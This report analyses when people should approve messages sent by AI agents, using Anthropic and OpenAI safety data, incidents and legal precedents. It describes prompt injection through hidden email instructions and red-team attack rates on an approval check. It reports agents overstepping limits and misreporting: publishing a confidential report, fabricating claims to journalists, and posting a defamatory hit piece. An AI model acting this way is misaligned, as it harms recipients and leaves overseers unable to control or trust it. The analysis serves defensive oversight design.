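Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so Auto mode's check may account for only part of the difference.

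Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may just be because plans contain more to disagree with. But a person who sees a plan to "email all 400 customers about the price rise" can judge whether that is a good idea, and only has to decide once.

### How far coding data apply to messages

Approval could be more or less effective for messages than for commands. Most people can read an email, but many users of a coding agent may not understand every command. Ruiz also knows things about her email that are not available to any general-purpose check, such as whether she minds Northside knowing about the hospital. The 13.6% could therefore be too low for short personal messages.

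It could be too high for a long series of similar emails. A programmer can see that a dangerous command looks different from the safe ones around it, but a reviewer has to check a wrong price in the 37th of 50 nearly identical emails against something else to notice the error.

Messages also leave less time to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably suggests that they were replacing approval with monitoring. Monitoring can work for code because a programmer who sees Claude editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but interrupting an agent after it has sent an email can only prevent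 further emails.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is convincing for actions such as opening a file or running a search, but weaker for the much smaller number of actions that nobody can undo.

In the same study, Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked for approval only before these actions, users would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every action, and might read them more carefully.

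The share of irreversible actions could be quite different for an office assistant, because software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls. The sample also counted calls rather than tasks, so an agent that edited 199 files and sent one email would contribute 200 calls, only one of them a message. An agent that only answered customers would send messages far more often. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some actions were simulated.

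The study also found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though not necessarily to approve the call. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some agents were already sending messages with little direction. One group of tool calls automatically sent reminders to people attending meetings, and Claude rated it 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk.

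### Messages that nobody authorized

OpenAI's Operator emailed the wrong recipient in a test without safeguards, so it did not ask the user to confirm first. With safeguards, it would have had to ask, because OpenAI included sending email among the actions that needed confirmation. The error was visible in the message, so the user would have had a fair chance of catching it.

In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's check blocked the attempt and prompted the employee to decide what to do next. An employee who had approved the original task would have had no reason to expect publication, so approving the task alone would not have been enough.

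Manual approval would also have paused the agent before the report went public, but the person approving might have taken the prompt for another attempt at the same upload. The check had an advantage because Anthropic has given it explicit rules about where confidential information may go, and it now examines whether some destinations are public or private. But Anthropic chose this example to show the check working, and readers can't tell from a few successes how many similar actions it missed.

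Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to leak data, into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the check should miss a smaller share of ordinary mistakes, but this test doesn't show the actual rate.

An outsider can also cause an unauthorized message through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an email to Ruiz might contain hidden text telling her agent to forward her bank statements to a stranger. If the agent tried to obey and the software asked her first, she would probably refuse. In Auto mode, she would be protected only if the model ignored the instruction or the check blocked the outgoing email.

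Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automatic review, and 19.03% of the time without it. Even with no permission checks, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%, so Anthropic's result is mostly due to the models themselves. The automatic review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review, and the comparison was commissioned by its competitor, so neither result should be treated as a permanent ranking.

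The unsolicited emails from iLands agents are harder to assess, because it is unclear how much their owners had approved. Asking the owner before each message was sent would have stopped an email that surprised the owner, but not one that did what the owner wanted, such as asking Adrian Barnett for sensitive data.

ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, according to the AI Agent Index, so a website can verify that a visit came from the agent. Someone who receives an email that the agent sent through a webmail site would not normally see that signature. The signature also identifies only the software, so it would not show whether a person had approved the message.

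## Choosing which agent messages a person should approve

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious to receive an email thanking him for his life's work. It came from "Claude Opus 4.5", an agent in AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that day was random acts of kindness. The agent picked Pike, found his address in the public record of a code change, and wrote and sent the email with no human review.

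The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed these steps from the project's logs. He objected to letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, because he thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He expects agents to make mistakes and did not treat those as the main problem.

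This argument supports requiring approval only for the first message to a stranger. Others want approval for everything that leaves the user's own systems.

### Approving everything, and the objections

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces an instruction file that lets an agent read files and search the web freely but requires it to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, or doing "anything that leaves the machine". The same file tells the agent to move files to the trash instead of deleting them permanently, so that a person can recover them, which isn't possible with an email that has reached someone else's inbox.

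Agents can send messages faster than a person can check them. The blogger behind AI Weirdness once received six emails from an agent within a minute. At two minutes per email, the agent's owner would have needed 12 minutes to check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the recommendation is a good one. A sent message can't be undone whether it says "See you at three" or makes a false accusation, so irreversibility alone is not enough to decide which messages a person should review.

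Small senders have a weaker case for citing volume as a reason not to review every message. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or fabrications, and only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Reading all 300 at two minutes each would have taken ten hours, or about 43 minutes a day, and a project without that much time for review could send fewer emails.

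People may also review messages less carefully when they have to review every one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without any prompt. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

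*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. She makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then gets steadily worse until she catches only a fifth of the dangerous ones. When software sent her all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the 64% it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue was programmed in, so the simulation can't show when real people tire. But it does show how asking someone about a harmless action could leave them less attention for a later question.

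Another argument for approval is that the recipient never agreed to deal with a machine. AI Weirdness warns that letting an agent interact with people unsupervised risks annoying or even harassing them. But approval does little to protect the recipient if the owner is happy to send the message, as with the iLands emails.

Requiring approval can also push messages onto channels that nobody checks. After Pike complained, AI Village told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison first thought it should have disabled their email accounts instead, but then realized that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail. Owners can also evade a check, as brokers did when they texted clients over WhatsApp.

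*Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement that one person uses. The agent can read email but has no internet connection, so it writes its drafts to a text file for a person to review. The file is plain text so that nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. The agent therefore cannot switch to a channel that nobody checks. Fowler accepts that this arrangement makes the agent far less capable. It would not help someone who wants her agent to rearrange a meeting while she is asleep.

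Approval should also make someone accountable for the message. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python library, rejected code submitted by an agent, and the agent published a 1,100-word post calling him prejudiced. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator and claimed not to have reviewed the post. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

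Shambaugh can't verify this account. He puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. If the software had required approval, the operator would have had to stop the post or take responsibility for it, and there would be less need to guess who was behind it. But an anonymous approval would still have left Shambaugh with nobody to hold to account. A principal's approval matters partly because the brokerage must record her name and FINRA can find her.

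Approval by a named person can also become a formality, as with the clicker agents who launched calls without knowing anything about the people they were calling. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a company's email agent that writes an email and waits for approval from the person who started the task. That person knows what the email is for but also wants it sent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee it, and suggests testing reviewers with planted errors. A company can do both, but someone using an agent at home has no colleague to ask. Her software could still plant an occasional error and tell her if she missed it.

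### How good a selection has to be

Most of these objections apply to asking a person to approve every message. Whether it is better to ask about only some messages depends on how well the sender can pick out the ones a person should approve.

A company's agents send 2,000 external messages a day, of which 20 are bad, and a person needs two minutes to check each message. Checking all of them takes about 67 hours, more than eight reviewers can do in an eight-hour day. Checking a selected 5%, or 100 messages, takes 3.3 hours.

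Assume that people who read everything catch 70% of the bad messages, while someone who reads only 100 messages catches 90% of the bad ones she sees. Full review then stops 14 bad messages a day. Selective review stops more only if:

**share of bad messages selected × catch rate on the selected messages > catch rate when people read everything**

With these figures, the selection must contain at least 78% of the bad messages to do as well, because 78% × 90% is about 70%.

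| How the company chooses what to read | Share of bad messages selected | Bad messages stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 14 |
| A random 5% | 5% | about 1 |
| A 5% selection that finds half | 50% | 9 |
| A 5% selection that breaks even | 78% | 14 |
| A 5% selection that finds 89% | 89% | 16 |

To break even, the company needs about 16 bad messages in the 100 it selects, while a random 100 would contain one on average. If its software caught 89% of the bad messages, as Claude Code's check did with planted commands, it would flag about 18 of them. To keep the selection to 100, it could then wrongly flag only 82 of the 1,980 good messages, or about 4%. No one has shown that any software can be this accurate on ordinary business email.

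The answer also depends heavily on how many faults reviewers catch when they check every message. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a careful reviewer who saw a selection containing 15% of the bad messages would stop about as many. If they caught 95%, even a perfect selection would do worse, because the careful reviewer stops only 90% of the bad messages she sees. A company should therefore measure both catch rates with planted faults before it chooses between full and selective review.

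Some bad messages do more harm than others, but the rule counts them all equally. A selection that misses ten wrong meeting times but includes the one false claim about a customer's debt may prevent more harm than full review. A company can account for this by weighting each type of fault by its harm and using the share of total harm instead of the share of messages.

At $100 an hour, full review costs about $6,700 a day and selective review about $330. If the faults are minor, a company that can't reach 78% might reasonably accept stopping nine bad messages for $330.

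If one person supervises several agents, the company should count their questions together, because ten agents that each ask ten questions a day leave that person with 100 to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one human and concludes that a central system should count the attention each question uses against asking it. The paper also recommends letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved. Its model assumes that the human always answers correctly, so it accounts for delays from a tired reviewer but not for her mistakes.

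### Ways of choosing

Broker-dealer rules and robocall law both specify which messages need a check, and each main option for choosing which agent messages a person should approve resembles part of one or both.

| What the person does | Closest precedent | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every message | A principal approves each retail communication | One approval can cover thousands of readers, while an agent may write a new text for each |
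| Approves first contact with each recipient | A recipient's consent under the TCPA covers later calls | Consent comes from the recipient, not the sender |
| Approves a template or campaign | A principal approves a form letter with blanks | An agent may rewrite the argument as well as the blanks |
| Approves messages above a recipient count | Approval normally starts above 25 retail investors in 30 days | The rule counts readers of one communication, but an agent's texts may all differ |
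| Approves listed content | Rule 2210 exempts some messages that promote nothing, and the FCC requires written consent for advertising | Those lists suit a single trade or purpose, while an agent may write about anything |
| Can stop a message during a delay | New brokerages file public advertisements 10 business days before use | FINRA's staff review the filing, while an agent's owner may not be looking |
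| Reads a sample after sending | Firms review brokers' individual emails this way | A client knows which firm to complain to, while a stranger may not know who sent the message |

Requiring approval for the first message to each new recipient fits Willison's argument best, because a person decides whether to contact each stranger. It also takes little effort for anyone who mostly writes to people they know. Someone who sends 200 emails a month, 15 of them to new recipients, approves only those 15.

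Some consumer agents already check with the user before writing to someone the user hasn't approved. In a test in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a user called Evan told his agent to email a woman called Carla, who then asked the agent to write to a removal firm. One agent checked with Evan first because he had told it to contact only Carla. When he refused, it did not write to the firm.

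A person who approves only the first message may miss harm that comes later in the correspondence. Ana Ruiz might approve a harmless first email to Northside Heating, and the agent might then mention her hospital appointment in the third.

Approving a template or campaign takes even less time, but agents can drift from what the person approved. When AI Village's agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, most began truthfully, but Tekofsky found that they started inventing things after about five to ten emails. One claimed that major healthcare organizations across the country were using the game. Someone who approved the campaign after reading the first four emails might have found nothing wrong.

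In an earlier batch, the agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, a charity, declined it. One agent told the others that the refusal counted as "social proof", and dozens of emails later another claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. A reviewer would have had no reason to doubt that email without seeing Heifer's reply as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

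Sometimes the campaign itself is the problem, so an approval should cover some finished messages as well as the plan. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) describes a growing number of emails apparently written by asking an AI to find 500 people and send each a customized promotion. He thinks they are worse than an identical email to everyone because they are fundamentally dishonest. The owner who gave that instruction would approve the campaign, but he might change his mind after reading 20 of the finished emails, each claiming a special connection with its recipient.

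A recipient threshold identifies mass mailing without any need to judge content. AI Village's agents were attempting about 21 emails a day, so a limit of 25 recipients in 30 days would have required approval on the second day. For this to work, the software should count everyone the owner's agents write to for the same purpose, even if the wording varies. But a threshold won't catch a threat sent to one person, and public posts need a separate rule because nobody knows in advance how many people will read them.

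Listing the content that needs approval focuses the reviewer's attention where mistakes do the most harm. One of the sample policies in *RePolicy* (2026) requires a person to confirm the final text and recipients of high-impact external messages. In its example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a database, and the agent emails the password to a contractor's outside address without asking first.

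A sensible list of messages for a person to approve would include those containing private information, legal or financial claims, accusations against named people, or offers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a contract made by a human agent binds the person he represents if the agent has authority to make it and discloses whom he represents. If courts treat software the same way, an AI agent that offers a customer the wrong price may commit its owner to honouring it.

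The list works only if software recognizes what is on it. It also can't cover everything, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Even a clear rule can fail if the agent has to apply it. In another of the consumer tests, Evan told his agent never to copy his wife, Noor, on emails to suppliers. One agent said it wouldn't, then copied her on an email to a tile studio. Ordinary software that checks recipients against a list of blocked addresses would have caught this without anyone reading the email.

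A delay requires nothing from the reviewer when the message is fine. If an agent holds each email for ten minutes and sends six a minute, 60 are waiting when the first one leaves. An owner who spots a mistake in the first can stop all of them. Software can also use the time to check the facts again. In the example of the landlord, a tenant who paid at 5:55 would not get the 6 p.m. demand if the agent held it until 6:10 and then checked the account again. But if the landlord is on a flight and software can't detect the error, a delay only postpones the harm.

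Checking a random sample of messages after they are sent can't stop the bad ones in that sample, but it takes the least work to learn how often the agents go wrong. If the company in the example reads 100 random messages each day, it will find about one bad message a day, or about 20 over 20 working days. That is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%. The company can then have a person approve the kinds of message that fail most.

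Combining these options therefore seems best. The company could require approval for listed content and first contact with strangers, delay everything else for a few minutes, and review a sample of what goes out. If first contacts alone exceed what its reviewers can read, contacting fewer strangers is usually the better remedy.

### What the recipient still lacks

Even if a person at Sage had approved the email to Pike, Pike would not have agreed to receive it. Recipients need their own protections, mainly consent, disclosure and a way to refuse further messages.

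Requiring the recipient's consent before every email an agent sends, as the TCPA does for prerecorded calls, would be too strict. Ruiz's agent would need Northside's consent before emailing to move an appointment that Northside had made with her. Her existing dealings with the company seem a good enough reason to write. That reason doesn't apply when an agent writes to a researcher who has never heard of its owner. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an open question whose consent should count when an agent affects people who have never dealt with it.

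Disclosure is easier. The email to Pike included a notice that he was interacting with an AI system, but the sender was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. A useful disclosure should therefore identify the agent as an AI and name the person or organization responsible for it.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that the law of agency encourages people to disclose that an AI agent is acting for them but doesn't require it. One reason it gives for building disclosure into agents is that a restaurant or hotel could then refuse to deal with them. A researcher who gets an emailed question about her work may likewise choose to answer a person but not a machine, which she can do only if she can tell which sent it.

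Legislators have focused much more on disclosure than on approval. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) refers to nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. Many such measures concern businesses and their customers. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes a Maine law that requires clear disclosure when software deals with consumers in trade and commerce. The California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026), which the governor approved on 28 September, prohibits large private businesses from representing a customer service chatbot as human.

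An agent that asks a stranger for data is not serving a customer, so these laws may not cover it. The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) would have covered it. The bill would have required anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot identifies itself at first contact and answers truthfully when people ask about it. A committee held the bill in August 2025. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1886* (2026) would also require disclosure when someone is communicating with AI. Steptoe (2026) reports that a narrower Illinois bill on customer service systems failed.

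Another Californian proposal, the Legislature's *AB 2412* (2026), comes closer to what a recipient might want. When state agencies use generative AI to write to people, the bill calls for a disclaimer at the start of each letter or email and information on how to contact a human employee. A human contact is useful because it lets the recipient correct a mistake that the sender missed. The bill's final committee hearing was cancelled in June.

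No known 2026 law or bill requires a person to approve each message an agent sends, though there are so many bills that one may exist. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June, would regulate the relationship between the agent and its user. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that users would give agents documented, limited and revocable authorization to deal with large online platforms. Users would therefore approve the agent rather than its messages. Agents would owe their users duties similar to those of a fiduciary, someone who must put a client's interests first. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents. Strangers who receive an agent's emails would gain little from the duties or the registry, even if the agent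 served its user loyally.

Governments in Asia have come closer to addressing approval. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that three Chinese government bodies issued a policy document on agents on 8 May 2026. The document separates decisions that only users may make, those that agents may make with the user's authorization, and those that agents may make alone, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Users keep the final say under the policy. Which category an email falls into presumably depends on what the email does.

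Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for information and media technology, advises organizations to require human approval at significant points in an agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit that oversight regularly. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but its advice on audits addresses a weakness that Rule 2210 largely doesn't address.

An opt-out is the simplest of the three protections to provide. AI Weirdness asks any agents reading the blog to respect it when people say no, but this depends on each agent noticing and obeying the request. It would be more reliable for the owner's software to keep one list of people who have refused and block all of the owner's agents from messaging them. The software could add people within minutes, so there is no good reason to take the ten business days that CAN-SPAM allows for marketing email. However, an opt-out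 can't prevent the first message, which was the only one Pike received.

### Six messages

The table below applies this reasoning to six written messages. The recommendations are judgments based on thin evidence, and a sender with good data on its own agents' mistakes could reasonably choose differently. An agent that phoned the same people with a synthetic voice would generally need their consent as well.

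A public accusation is the clearest case for approval, because it can do lasting harm to someone who never dealt with the agent, and a correction may not reach everyone who read it. Few people need to publish so many accusations that reading each one is a burden. The promotion is a harder case. Approving every email would be safest, but an owner who sends 400 is unlikely to read them all carefully.

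| Message | Should a person approve it first? | What to check | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting reminder to people who accepted the invitation | No. Read a sample afterwards | Software compares the time and place with the calendar | A way to turn reminders off |
| Ruiz's email asking Northside to move her furnace check | Usually not. Hold it for a few minutes, but require approval if it contains private information | The date, the recipient and anything the agent took from her calendar or mailbox | Ruiz's name and a way to reach her |
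| A request for data from a researcher the owner has never contacted | Yes, each one | Whether the request is worth the researcher's time, and what the agent promises in return | Disclosure that an AI wrote it, the owner's name and an opt-out that covers all the owner's agents |
| 400 customized emails promoting a new product | Yes. Approve the recipients, the fixed claims and a random sample of finished emails, then release them in batches | Invented facts, false familiarity and any drift between early and late emails | The same disclosure and opt-out, and an honest reason for the email |
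| A demand for overdue rent | Yes, each one | The tenant's account just before sending, the amount and any legal threat | A person to contact if the demand is wrong |
| A public post accusing a named person of misconduct | Yes, by a named person who did not ask for the post, if possible | The evidence for each claim, including sources outside the draft | The approver's name, a chance to reply before publication and a way to get errors corrected |
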